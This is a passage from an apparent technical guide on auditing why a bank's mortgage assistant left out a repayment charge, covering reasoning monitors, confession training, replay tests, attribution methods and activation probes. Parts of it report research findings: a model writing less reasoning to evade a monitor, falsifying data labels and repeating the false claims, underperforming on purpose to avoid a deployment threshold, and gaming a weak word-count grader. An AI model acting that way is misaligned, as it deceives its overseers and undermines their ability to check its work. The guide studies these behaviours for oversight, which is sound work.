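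Telling a model about an audit can have the same effect. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When a message told Astra about the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. In another test, where OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, merely mentioning monitoring made little difference. Still, the bank has a reason not to say in its system prompt that somebody will read the reasoning.

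OpenAI stresses that most of its worrying results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It also found that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. Together, these findings mean that a model upgrade could improve the bank's replies while leaving less evidence about the bad ones. Operators do receive the count of reasoning tokens, which at least shows when there was little or no reasoning to read.

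Future models may leave even less readable reasoning to audit. Fortune (2026) reports that experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers so that the model can do more computation between written tokens. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it hasn't yet found the cause.

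### Reasoning can cause an omission

The chain of thought may record why the charge went missing, but it may also be part of the cause. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts with one to three simple constraints, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. They ran each prompt as written and again with an instruction to reason step by step first. Of the 14 models, 13 met a smaller share of the constraints when they reasoned first.

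| Model | Without the instruction to reason | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% |

The drop was large in some models and negligible in others, including the two strongest in the table as of early 2025. On a second set of prompts, whose constraints depended on one another, DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.1 points. Newer models may not have the problem.

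Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 examples to see what had gone wrong. Reasoning helped with formats and unusual wording, but it sometimes led models to focus on the content and miss a simple limit, or to add a helpful remark that broke a rule. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one. When models reasoned first, they gave less attention to the words stating the constraints while writing their answers. Part of that drop may be mechanical, because attention weights add up to one and the reasoning adds hundreds of tokens to share them.

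If the mortgage assistant reasoned at length about how overpaying reduces interest, it could have left out the charge in the same way. The finding also means that a bank that turns on reasoning, or raises the effort setting, to get a fuller summary will change the replies it wants to explain.

### Rules a model follows but doesn't list

One of the six causes is a trained rule, such as a reluctance to quote personal financial figures. The bank can't look this up in the context, so it might ask the model whether it has such a rule. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested how well asking works in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The constraint was a ban on five recipe ingredients: garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar.

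Agarwal taught models to avoid five ingredients in two ways, neither of which stated the rule. One group learned from recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients, and another was rewarded for recipes without them. The share of answers that avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal then asked each model what it would use in a dish, and which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use. The models trained on edited recipes named an average of 0.16 of the five banned ingredients, and the models trained by reward named 0.07.

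Models that nearly always obeyed the rule almost never named the ingredients it banned. The untrained model scored 0.48, but it had no ban to report, so the lower scores after training don't show a loss of self-knowledge. A perfect score was also not possible, because many dishes don't contain all five ingredients.

Another test suggests the reason is that training made the models less likely to name banned ingredients in any setting, including an answer about the ban. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the untrained model named at least one banned ingredient for 93% of dishes. The figure fell to 36% after training on edited recipes and to 14% after training by reward. An assistant trained to avoid quoting personal charges might likewise avoid mentioning charges when the bank asks why it left one out.

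Agarwal concludes that the models can't list their constraints on request but still have access to them, partly because one model predicted its own use of the ingredients with 87.8% accuracy. That evidence is hard to interpret because the model left garlic out of only 19% of its recipes, so it doesn't seem to have learned the ban.

A requested explanation may also repeat an earlier falsehood. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. OpenAI reports that in follow-up questioning, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction. Such cases are very rare, but they arise when a reviewer asks a model to account for its work.

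### Training a model to confess

Ordinary training rewards an explanation for many things besides accuracy, such as sounding helpful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward accuracy alone. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a second output, which OpenAI calls a confession. The confession contains:

1. a list of every explicit and implicit instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have satisfied;
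2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one;
3. any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls that came up.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions, which are close to decision records written by the model itself. A separate reward model scored each confession on whether its list was complete, its analysis accurate and its uncertainties covered. This score never affected the reward for the main answer, so a model that admitted breaking an instruction kept the answer's reward and received a further reward for the admission.

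Barak and colleagues, who worked on the method, give an example of why honesty should earn more reward. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of writing a working solution and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so training favours the trick. The grader of the confession may be just as easy to fool and accept a false denial half the time. But if it accepts an honest admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average. Admissions are usually easy to support because the model can point to what it did.

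An experiment with word counts supports this. OpenAI asked a model for sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words and used a weak grader that counted badly. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the grader became worse at spotting failures. The model's confessions improved over the same period, although the same weak grader scored them. By the end, its confessions reported nearly all its failures to meet the word counts.

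#### What the 4.4% means

OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the probability of a false negative was 4.4%. A false negative here means that the model failed to comply and then didn't confess. The 4.4% is a share of all answers, and a reviewer would want to know the share of failures:

$$P(\text{no confession} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(\text{failure and no confession})}{P(\text{failure})}.$$

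The result depends on how often the model failed.

| Share of answers that failed | Share of failures not confessed, if false negatives are 4.4% of answers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 5% | 88% |

At a failure rate of 30%, about 15% of failures would go unreported. The bottom rows show why the bank can't take 4.4% as the chance of missing an omitted charge. They don't predict what would happen in a bank, because a model that failed less often would probably also produce fewer false negatives. The bank would have to measure that chance directly, by requesting confessions for replies it already knows are faulty. It should also request them for sound replies, since the 4.4% doesn't include confessions to failures that never happened.

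#### More honest or more thorough

Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely confessed to bad behaviour that hadn't occurred. When the model had behaved badly, the trained version more often named an objective it had failed as a result, while the untrained version was more likely to express uncertainty about whether the behaviour had occurred.

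That is a real improvement, but it may not reflect greater honesty, because a model that checks its work more carefully or commits more readily to a verdict would produce the same change. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a setting where the untrained model knowingly gives false confessions and the trained model doesn't. A company worried about deceptive models needs that evidence, while the bank would benefit from a more thorough check whatever the reason.

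The kind of failure that confessions miss is a bigger problem for the mortgage case. OpenAI found that nearly all the misses occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Nobody instructed the assistant to state the charge, so it has to infer that requirement from a policy passage and the size of the overpayment. If it misread the 10% rule, it would probably misread it again when asked to confess, and report no mistake. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a model might honestly answer the questions people ask and still leave out what they didn't know to ask about.

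#### Whether a rule was broken, and why

A confession is better suited to reporting that a model broke a rule than to explaining why. OpenAI draws this distinction itself, and says the chain of thought can show how the model arrived at its answer. In one of Barak and colleagues' tests, models learned that they wouldn't be deployed if they scored above 50%, and some then gave wrong answers on purpose. In many of the confessions the judge counted as misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the deployment threshold as its reason.

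Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor that had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though in some it did better. They point out that confessions weren't designed for this task. But the bank is asking the same kind of question when it asks whether the word limit caused the omission.

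Confessions worked even when the model had answered without any chain of thought, which could make them more valuable as models write down less of their reasoning. They are still a proof of concept, and the system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions them only as one possible way to maintain monitorability.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to keep the honest reporter separate from the model it reports on. It puts the reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software switches off while the main model answers. Training the adapter therefore can't change the answers, whereas confession training adjusts the same weights that produce them. A bank that rents a closed model normally can't add such an adapter, but one that runs an open model could.

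The bank can still send an ordinary model a request worded like OpenAI's and use the resulting report to guide further checks. It should first ask the model to list the constraints, without naming the charge. If the model lists the charge and marks it as missing, it can at least recognise the requirement when it reviews the reply. The bank should also check that its system prompt doesn't tell the assistant to present its answers as complete or compliant, because that instruction would still be in the model's context when it wrote the report.

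### How to record "not relevant"

Asking why the reply left out the charge was a poor way for the bank to begin, because it revealed to the model that a charge existed and that somebody thought the reply should have mentioned it. The bank could instead ask, in a fresh copy of the conversation, what the customer would pay in charges on £15,000. An answer of "Nothing, because she can overpay £16,000" would support the wrong-balance explanation. An answer of "£90" would be only weak evidence against it, since the new question directs the model to a calculation it may not have made the first time.

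The bank should also ask more than once, from the same starting point each time, because the model's explanations vary between runs, as its answers do. The entry in the decision record might then look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | Model's explanation, requested two days after the reply |
| Question | "Why did your reply not mention the early repayment charge?" |
| Answer | The charge was not relevant, because the customer asked only whether she could overpay |
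| Conditions | Same model version, full saved context, encrypted reasoning included |
| Repeats | Ten requests: "not relevant" six times, the word limit three times, the adviser once |
| Fits these causes | Misapplied 10%, word limit, referral |
| Status | Untested claim about the cause |

The six answers out of ten that gave "not relevant" as the cause show only what this model tends to write when asked this question. They don't mean there is a 60% chance that this was the cause. Even ten identical answers could all repeat the same plausible mistake.

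"Not relevant" also contains two claims, which the record should keep separate. The first is that the charge was irrelevant under the policy. The register shows that M-01 applied, so this is false and the reviewer can immediately reject it as a justification. The second is that the model left the charge out because it treated it as irrelevant, which could still be true. If so, the model should state the charge when the customer asks, "Can I overpay £15,000, and what will it cost me?" The bank can check this by running the request again with her question changed to that wording.

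## Testing the cause by running the request again

The bank can resend the saved request with one element changed and see whether the charge appears, rather than rely on the model's own explanation for why it was missing. Having another model read the transcript and name the cause works badly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed agent runs on which the best judge model identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time.

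The same request can produce a different reply each time, so a replay test runs each version of the request many times.

1. Restore the saved context.
2. Fix the model version and the recorded settings.
3. Decide which outcome to count and which changes to try. Here the outcome is a reply that meets M-01, the register's entry for the charge.
4. Run the unchanged request, say 20 times. The original reply isn't one of the 20, because the bank picked it for its failure.
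5. Change one constraint, leave the rest alone, and run that version 20 times too.
6. Have someone count the outcomes without knowing which version produced which reply.

The bank should alternate between versions so that if the provider changes its service during the test, the change affects every version equally.

### Twenty runs of each version

For each version, the bank calculates the share of replies that state the charge. If that share is $\hat p$ for the unchanged request and $\hat p'$ for the changed one, with $n$ runs of each, the estimated effect and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

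$$\hat\Delta = \hat p' - \hat p, \qquad \hat\Delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p'(1-\hat p')}{n} + \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The results below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Version of the request | Charge stated | Difference from unchanged | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 of 20 | | |
| Without the 60-word limit | 17 of 20 | 65 points | 41 to 89 |
| Without the adviser instruction | 5 of 20 | 5 points | −21 to 31 |

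For the word limit, the difference is $0.85 - 0.20 = 0.65$, give or take 0.235. The formula is rough with so few runs. Wilson's method, which Shah uses for single proportions, works better in small samples, and an interval built from it would be about 0.35 to 0.80. Either way, the effect is large and well above zero.

The interval for the adviser instruction includes both zero and an effect of 30 points, so the bank can't tell whether the instruction made a difference. The bank would need about 134 runs of each version to narrow the interval to 10 points either side of the estimate.

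A person can read 60 short replies in an hour. If the bank uses a judge model instead, the judge's mistakes will shrink the measured effect. A judge that correctly labels 90% of the replies without the charge and 95% of those with it would turn a true difference of 65 points into about 55. If the bank tried ten constraints and none had any effect, the chance that at least one interval would exclude zero could be as high as 40%, which is why the third step comes before the runs.

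The test itself is also worth checking against a known cause. Shah tried his method on artificial cases with planted causes, and the bank can do the same by adding "do not mention charges" to a prompt that normally produces a response mentioning the charge, then running the test on the changed prompt.

### What the 65 points support

With this model and this context, the word limit made the omission much more likely. The runs without the limit also help to assess the other five causes, because everything else was still in place and the charge appeared in 17 of 20 replies. The ban on recommendations, the referral and any trained reluctance to quote charges were therefore not enough to suppress it by themselves, although any of them may have added to the limit's effect. Those 17 replies had to give the right figure or the right rule to meet M-01, so the model can apply the 10% correctly. Replies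 to the unchanged request left out the charge in 16 of 20 runs, so the omission was not just chance.

The customer who paid £90 will want to know about her own reply. A difference between rates can't settle a single case, but it does set a lower bound. The limit raised the omission rate from 15% to 80%, so taking the rates at face value, the share of omissions that wouldn't have happened without it is at least

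$$\frac{0.80 - 0.15}{0.80} \approx 0.81.$$

A closer answer would require rerunning the changed request with the same random draws that produced her reply. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes how to do this. The software keeps the random numbers it used to sample each token, edits the prompt, and generates a new reply with the same numbers. A bank that ran its own model could store these numbers, but one that rents a model normally never sees them.

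None of this shows that the model had a reason, such as a judgement that there was no room. There was room, and the limit may have made an early full stop more probable. A model's account of how its prompt affects its response can also be wrong. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for words whose removal changes what the model writes, even though the model judges that removing them would change nothing, and calls this pattern phantom context influence.

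The model's explanation that the charge was not relevant still needs testing, by keeping the 60-word limit and changing the question so that it also asks about the cost. If nearly every reply then states the charge, 60 words are enough to include it, and the limit removes only what the question didn't ask for. In that case, "not relevant" and "the word limit" would both describe the same behaviour.

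### When either of two constraints is enough

Changing one element at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the bank's system prompt had also told the assistant to answer in two sentences, and the replay gave these counts (again invented) of replies that state the charge.

| | With the 60-word limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the two-sentence rule | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Without it | 4 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

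Removing both the limit and the two-sentence rule gains 65 points. Removing the limit alone gains 5 points, and removing the rule alone gains nothing, because either one is enough to keep the answer short. A reviewer who removed them only one at a time would conclude that neither was the cause.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a measured example that uses cooperating agents instead of instructions. A calculation covering different combinations of three agents credited them with 3, 11 and 0 points. Removing them one at a time gave 0, 8 and 0, so the first agent appeared to contribute nothing.

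The reverse can also happen, when an omission requires two constraints together, such as the word limit and the referral. Removing either instruction would then bring the charge back, so each would look fully responsible, and the two effects would add up to about twice the real total. The mortgage results count against this explanation, since the charge hardly ever returned when only the referral was removed.

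A standard way to share credit is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It averages what a constraint adds over every order in which the constraints could have arrived. With the omission rates from the table, the two shares are

$$\phi_{\text{limit}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.80 - 0.15) + (0.80 - 0.75)\big] = 0.35,$$

$$\phi_{\text{two sentences}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.75 - 0.15) + (0.80 - 0.80)\big] = 0.30.$$

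They sum to 0.65, which is the effect of removing both. In Shah's artificial case with two jointly necessary steps, an estimate of this kind gave 0.44 and 0.45. The total was 0.909, and the true value was 0.91.

But the shares don't show how the constraints combine. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) works through a case where either of two contributors is sufficient, and each receives a share of one half. They would also receive one half each if both were necessary. To fix the problem, the bank would have to relax both constraints in the first case but only one in the second. The decision record should therefore keep the four rates as well as any shares calculated from them.

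### Removing many combinations

The number of combinations doubles with each constraint, and *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among retrieved sources, notes that an exact Shapley value needs all of them. For the mortgage prompt that is manageable. The bank can remove the ban, the referral and the word limit, which makes eight versions, or 160 runs at 20 each. (Removing the policy text would tell it nothing, since the model would then have no charge to state.)

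*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which tested every combination of three instruction components and measured how often models called a tool. Naming the requested operation made tool calls less frequent in six of the seven openly available models but raised their rate by 13.6 points in Mistral-7B. The bank can't assume that an effect measured on one model will have the same size, or even the same direction, on another.

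With dozens of passages in the context, nobody can try every combination. Most current methods for this descend from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, who named the problem context attribution. Their method divides the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and describes each cut-down version by a list $v$ of ones and zeros, with a zero for every sentence removed. It then computes how probable the original response $R$ to the query $Q$ would be with what remains of the context $C$:

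$$f(v) = P\big(R \mid \text{Ablate}(C, v),\, Q\big).$$

After computing this for a few dozen random versions, the method fits a simple sum to the results, on a scale that stretches probabilities over the whole number line:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i.$$

Each weight $w_i$ is the score of one sentence. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This works well here because usually only a handful of sentences affect a given statement, so 32 random versions can be enough for a context of 98 sentences. Random removal also helps when two sentences have the same effect, since both are missing from about a quarter of the versions.

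Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and summarisation with two small open models. Even with 32 versions, it matched or beat the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time. When they planted a malicious instruction in the context, it received the highest score more than 95% of the time. The scores show which sentences caused a statement, but those sentences may not support it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, the misread sentence should still score highly.

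ContextCite explains text the model wrote, so it can't directly explain why a reply left out the charge. If the interface returns the probability of text the bank supplies, the bank could write the sentence it expected, insert it where the reply moved on without it, and score that sentence. Otherwise, the bank can generate replies to the random versions, mark whether each one states the charge, and fit a similar sum to those marks. This takes many more runs because a yes or no carries less information than a probability.

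Two successors reduce the computation needed by operators who run their own model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which uses the attention weights that a model already computes as it writes. A plain average of these weights is an unreliable guide to influence, so AT2 gives each attention head its own coefficient, learned from random removals on training examples. After that, AT2 needs no removals for a new reply and performs about as well as methods that make many.

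In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of removing each part of a prompt, using a number of model evaluations that doesn't grow with the prompt's length. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the model responds smoothly enough as parts of the prompt are gradually faded out. They tested the method as a proof of concept on 12 paragraphs, with a model of about a billion parameters, and acknowledge that removing the paragraphs one by one might have been faster. This method, too, estimates the effect of removing one part at a time, so in the two-sentence example it would find that neither constraint had an effect.

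#### Rules for systems that retrieve documents

*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for generating rules that an auditor can read without any statistics. A retention rule has the form "whenever these documents are present, the answer has this property", and an omission rule says the same about documents that are absent. The user supplies the property, such as "fails to state the charge". A rule must hold for every combination of the remaining documents, so the algorithm starts from the full set and works down. When a combination breaks the pattern, the algorithm skips all smaller sets within it, because none of them can support a rule.

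Ten documents have 1,024 combinations. In tests with GPT-5 Mini, the algorithm needed about 250 calls to find the omission rules, 500 for the retention rules and 750 for both together. For larger sets, the user can test documents in groups and split only the groups that affect the response. In an illustrative case with 50 documents, two of which caused harm only in combination, this took at most 78 calls.

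The bank could treat its constraints as if they were documents and look for the rule "whenever the word limit is present, the reply leaves out the charge". But such a rule must hold without exception, and the unchanged request produced the charge in 4 of 20 runs. With four removable constraints, eight combinations include the limit. If the model omits the charge 80% of the time in each, running each once would confirm the rule only $0.8^8$, or 17%, of the time. Taking the majority of ten runs per combination, as Rorseth and colleagues do in some of their tests, would raise that to about 95% but require 80 runs.

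| Method | Model calls to explain one reply | Finds causes that overlap or combine? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint removed at a time, 20 runs each | 80 for three constraints | No | Ordinary interface |
| Every combination, 20 runs each | 160 for three, 20,480 for ten | Yes | Ordinary interface |
| ContextCite | 32 for 98 sentences | Partly, since it only adds effects up | Probability of a supplied text |
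| AT2 | No removals, after training | Partly, for the same reason | Attention weights |
| Liaw and colleagues | Doesn't grow with the length of the prompt | No | Gradients inside the model |
| Rorseth and colleagues, one run each | 250 to 750 for ten documents | Yes | Ordinary interface |

Removing one item at a time is still a sensible start when money is short. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared this method with Shapley values for choosing passages and also found it reasonable on a low budget, though less accurate. If no single removal changes the rate much, the bank should suspect an overlap and try removing pairs.

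### Replies that vary at temperature zero

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should always give the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025 that the main cause is how servers group requests. The size of the group changes the order of the additions, and the group depends on who else is using the service.

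Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the sampling, but the arithmetic needs software whose results don't depend on the grouping. Results can also vary because servers often reuse stored computation for the opening of a prompt, which changes how many tokens they process in one pass. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this effect with requests sent strictly one at a time. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that ran the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

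The disturbance is tiny for most tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it is negligible when the model gives a token a probability close to 0 or 1, but significant when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. In the mortgage reply, "and" and "but" may both have had probabilities in that range.

A server can produce identical replies each time a request is run, but doing so slows it down. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer. The standard method for making answers reproducible slowed all 11 and cut throughput by 56%. This loss is shrinking, and *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the standard method while still producing the same tokens every time.

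If output were reproducible, an auditor could confirm that a log was genuine by sending the saved request and getting the saved reply back word for word. Reproducibility would help much less with finding the cause. If every prompt had exactly one reply, the bank would get one reply with the limit and one without, and a stray space in the prompt might have changed either of them. To recover the rates, the bank would have to vary the prompt in harmless ways. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly for studying the spread of a model's outputs instead of suppressing it, and I think that is right for replay tests.

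The replay should also use the live service's temperature, because a test at zero doesn't reproduce the settings customers used. Some recent models don't accept a temperature setting. Shah addresses this by reporting how often a replayed action matches the recorded one, so readers can judge how far to trust the reconstruction.

### Retired models and live tools

By the time a complaint arrives, the provider may have withdrawn the model version that wrote the reply. The bank can still send the saved request to the successor, but the result describes the successor, and Mistral-7B's behaviour shows how misleading that could be. The practical solution is to run the test within days of a failed check rather than wait for a complaint. Sixty runs of a short prompt cost very little. An organisation that hosts an open model can also archive the weights and the software that ran them.

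Tool results can change between the original request and the replay. The customer may owe £118,000 by then, so a fresh balance lookup would change the 10% charge to £11,800 at the same time as the test changes the constraint. The replay should therefore give the model the recorded result. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, replays from a cached result. It tests four conditions, with the user's message intact or masked and the tool result as received or cleaned, and none of the replays carries out a real action.

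If the changed request leads the assistant to call a tool it didn't call the first time, there is no recorded result to give it. The tester then has to invent a plausible result or stop the run. *CausalFlow* (2026) re-executes programming and arithmetic tasks, where it can check the answer, but for web browsing it has a model predict how the altered run would have ended. Such a prediction is much weaker evidence than an actual run, so the tester should note in the decision record which of the two was used.

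When an agent takes hundreds of steps, most of the compute goes into finding which step to change. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) estimates that a single replay takes seconds to minutes of processor time, and trains a lightweight predictor to rank which events to replay first. Changing an early step also means generating every later step again, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision can still make the run succeed.

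### Edits that change more than one thing

Deleting a constraint can leave a prompt that no longer makes sense. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which a model solved a puzzle about workers' output, and three parts of the prompt were removed in turn, with five runs each. Removing the instruction on units changed all five answers, while removing the size of the puzzle or the workers' rates changed only one of the five. This result understates how much those numbers mattered, because without them the model had nothing to calculate and fell back on small default answers that mostly matched the original one.

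The mortgage prompt still makes sense without its word limit, but deleting the limit removes both the cap and a sign that the customer wants a brief reply. The bank can learn more by raising the limit to 100, 150 and 200 words. If the share of replies that mention the charge rises steadily, length is the likely explanation. If it jumps as soon as the number changes and then stays flat, something about the original wording may be responsible.

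Almost any change to a prompt can shift an uncertain answer, so a harmless edit is a useful control. The bank could replace the customer's request for 60 words with a request for British spelling and run that version 20 times too. This removes the limit but keeps an instruction about style in the same place. The bank should also reword the limit ("no more than 60 words, please") without changing its meaning. If the rewording raised the rate by 30 points, much of the 65-point difference would be due to phrasing.

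### Rules that nobody can delete

Rules learned in training don't appear in the prompt, so the bank can't delete them and run the request again. It can instead add a sentence such as "you may quote charges to customers" and see whether the charge appears more often. A rise would be consistent with a trained rule against quoting charges, but it could also occur because the added sentence mentions charges. A second version should therefore mention charges without giving permission. Switching to another model would remove the rule but also change everything else about the model, so the bank couldn't tell which change caused a different response.

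*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to separate what a reply draws from the context from what it draws from the model's training. Its method removes each passage in turn and measures how much less probable the reply becomes. Passages with more than an equal share of the total drop count as support from the context, and the method attributes the rest to what the model already knew. This can fail when passages repeat the same information. If the policy and a leaflet both gave the 3% rate, removing either might change nothing, and the method would attribute the figure to the model's training even though it was in the context twice.

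Training contributed to the mortgage omission whatever the replay shows. A 60-word limit doesn't specify what to leave out, so that depended on what the model had learned to prioritize. With the same limit, another model might have kept the £90 and dropped the remark about interest.

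## Inspecting the model's internal computation

The replay tests showed that the word limit made the omission much more likely, but they didn't show what happened inside the model. The counts would be the same whether the model worked out the £90 and then left it out, or the request for a short answer kept it from considering charges at all.

A model's layers update a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token it processes. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each activation contains 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers update it in turn. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something a person can name, such as "Spanish" or "a fee". Researchers often treat a feature as a direction, and the further an activation lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. An intervention changes an activation while the model runs, for instance by removing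 a feature, without changing the prompt.

Inspection could show whether the model represented the charge while writing the reply, whether that representation affected the wording, and whether something else, such as the request for brevity, suppressed it. Reading the activations can establish only that the charge was represented. Showing influence or suppression requires intervening in the computation or tracing it.

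An inspection can examine the reply the customer actually received, which a replay test cannot. An engineer runs the saved context and the finished reply through the same model version as fixed text. This text must include any hidden reasoning, which the provider has to decrypt first. Because the model samples nothing, it recomputes the original activations, apart from small rounding differences. The provider therefore doesn't need to store the activations, which for Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 260 MB per 1,000 tokens at two bytes per number.

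### Probes for an ignored instruction

A probe is a simple formula that uses an activation to predict whether a concept is present. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w^\top h$. If the score is above some threshold, the probe predicts that the concept is present.

Someone with access to the model's internals could build a probe for the charge by running several hundred overpayment questions, half with payments above the 10% allowance and half below, and fitting weights that separate the two groups. Every question needs the same policy text, or the probe could succeed by detecting the words "3% charge". The balances also have to vary, or the probe could succeed by detecting the size of the payment. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes the same problem in probes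 that predict how a chain of reasoning will turn out. The length of the chain and the difficulty of the problem also predict the result, so a probe can score well by detecting only those.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe can detect which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. All eight models followed an instruction at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with it. When the two instructions conflicted, the models followed the system prompt between 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 96% of the time.

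On that model, a probe that read the last token of the prompt predicted which side's instruction the reply would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes. A classifier that saw only the type of constraint, the style of wording and which side had which instruction reached 80%, so the activations added 17 points. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 95% and 93%, or 20 and 16 points above the same kind of baseline. Even when a model disregards the system prompt nine times in ten, its activations can therefore still predict which side will win. Predicting the outcome doesn't show that the losing instruction influenced the reply.

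Those constraints mostly concerned format, wording and style. In Agarwal's experiment with banned recipe ingredients, probes at four depths of the model predicted only modestly well which ingredients a recipe would omit, and mostly for a minority of the ingredients. Asking the model which ingredients it would use gave better predictions than any probe.

Internal warning signs of a mistake also vary between models. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model produced its first word, whether its answer would be wrong. For models trained to follow instructions, the probes scored 0.61 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that one internal measure spiked 57 tokens before Phi-3-mini committed to a wrong answer, but found no warning in Mistral-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.2-3B.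 A bank that used such a signal to choose which replies to check could miss every omission if its model did not produce the signal.

### Steering as a test of a probe

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activation while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers have applied this to instructions since at least 2024, the year of *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024). In an audit, steering can test a probe. If a direction carries an instruction's influence, pushing along it should change how often the model obeys.

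Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on four of their conflicts. Adding the average of four probe directions, one from each conflict, raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% of coherent replies, although compliance hardly changed in two of the eight test conditions. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 16% and caused refusals and repetition. Counting compliance alone would have been misleading, because in one setting 28% of all replies passed the verifier although 98% were repetition loops.

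A good probe can be a poor steering direction for a simple statistical reason. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, each with a variance of 1. The first is higher by 1 on average when a charge applies. The second tracks the length of the customer's message and has the same average either way, but the two numbers rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The best probe subtracts some of the second number to cancel the variation they share:

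$$w_{\text{probe}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the averages of the two groups, and $\Sigma$ describes the variation within each group. Adding $w_{\text{probe}}$ to the activation would also shift the number for message length, which is unrelated to the charge, while adding $\Delta\mu$ would not.

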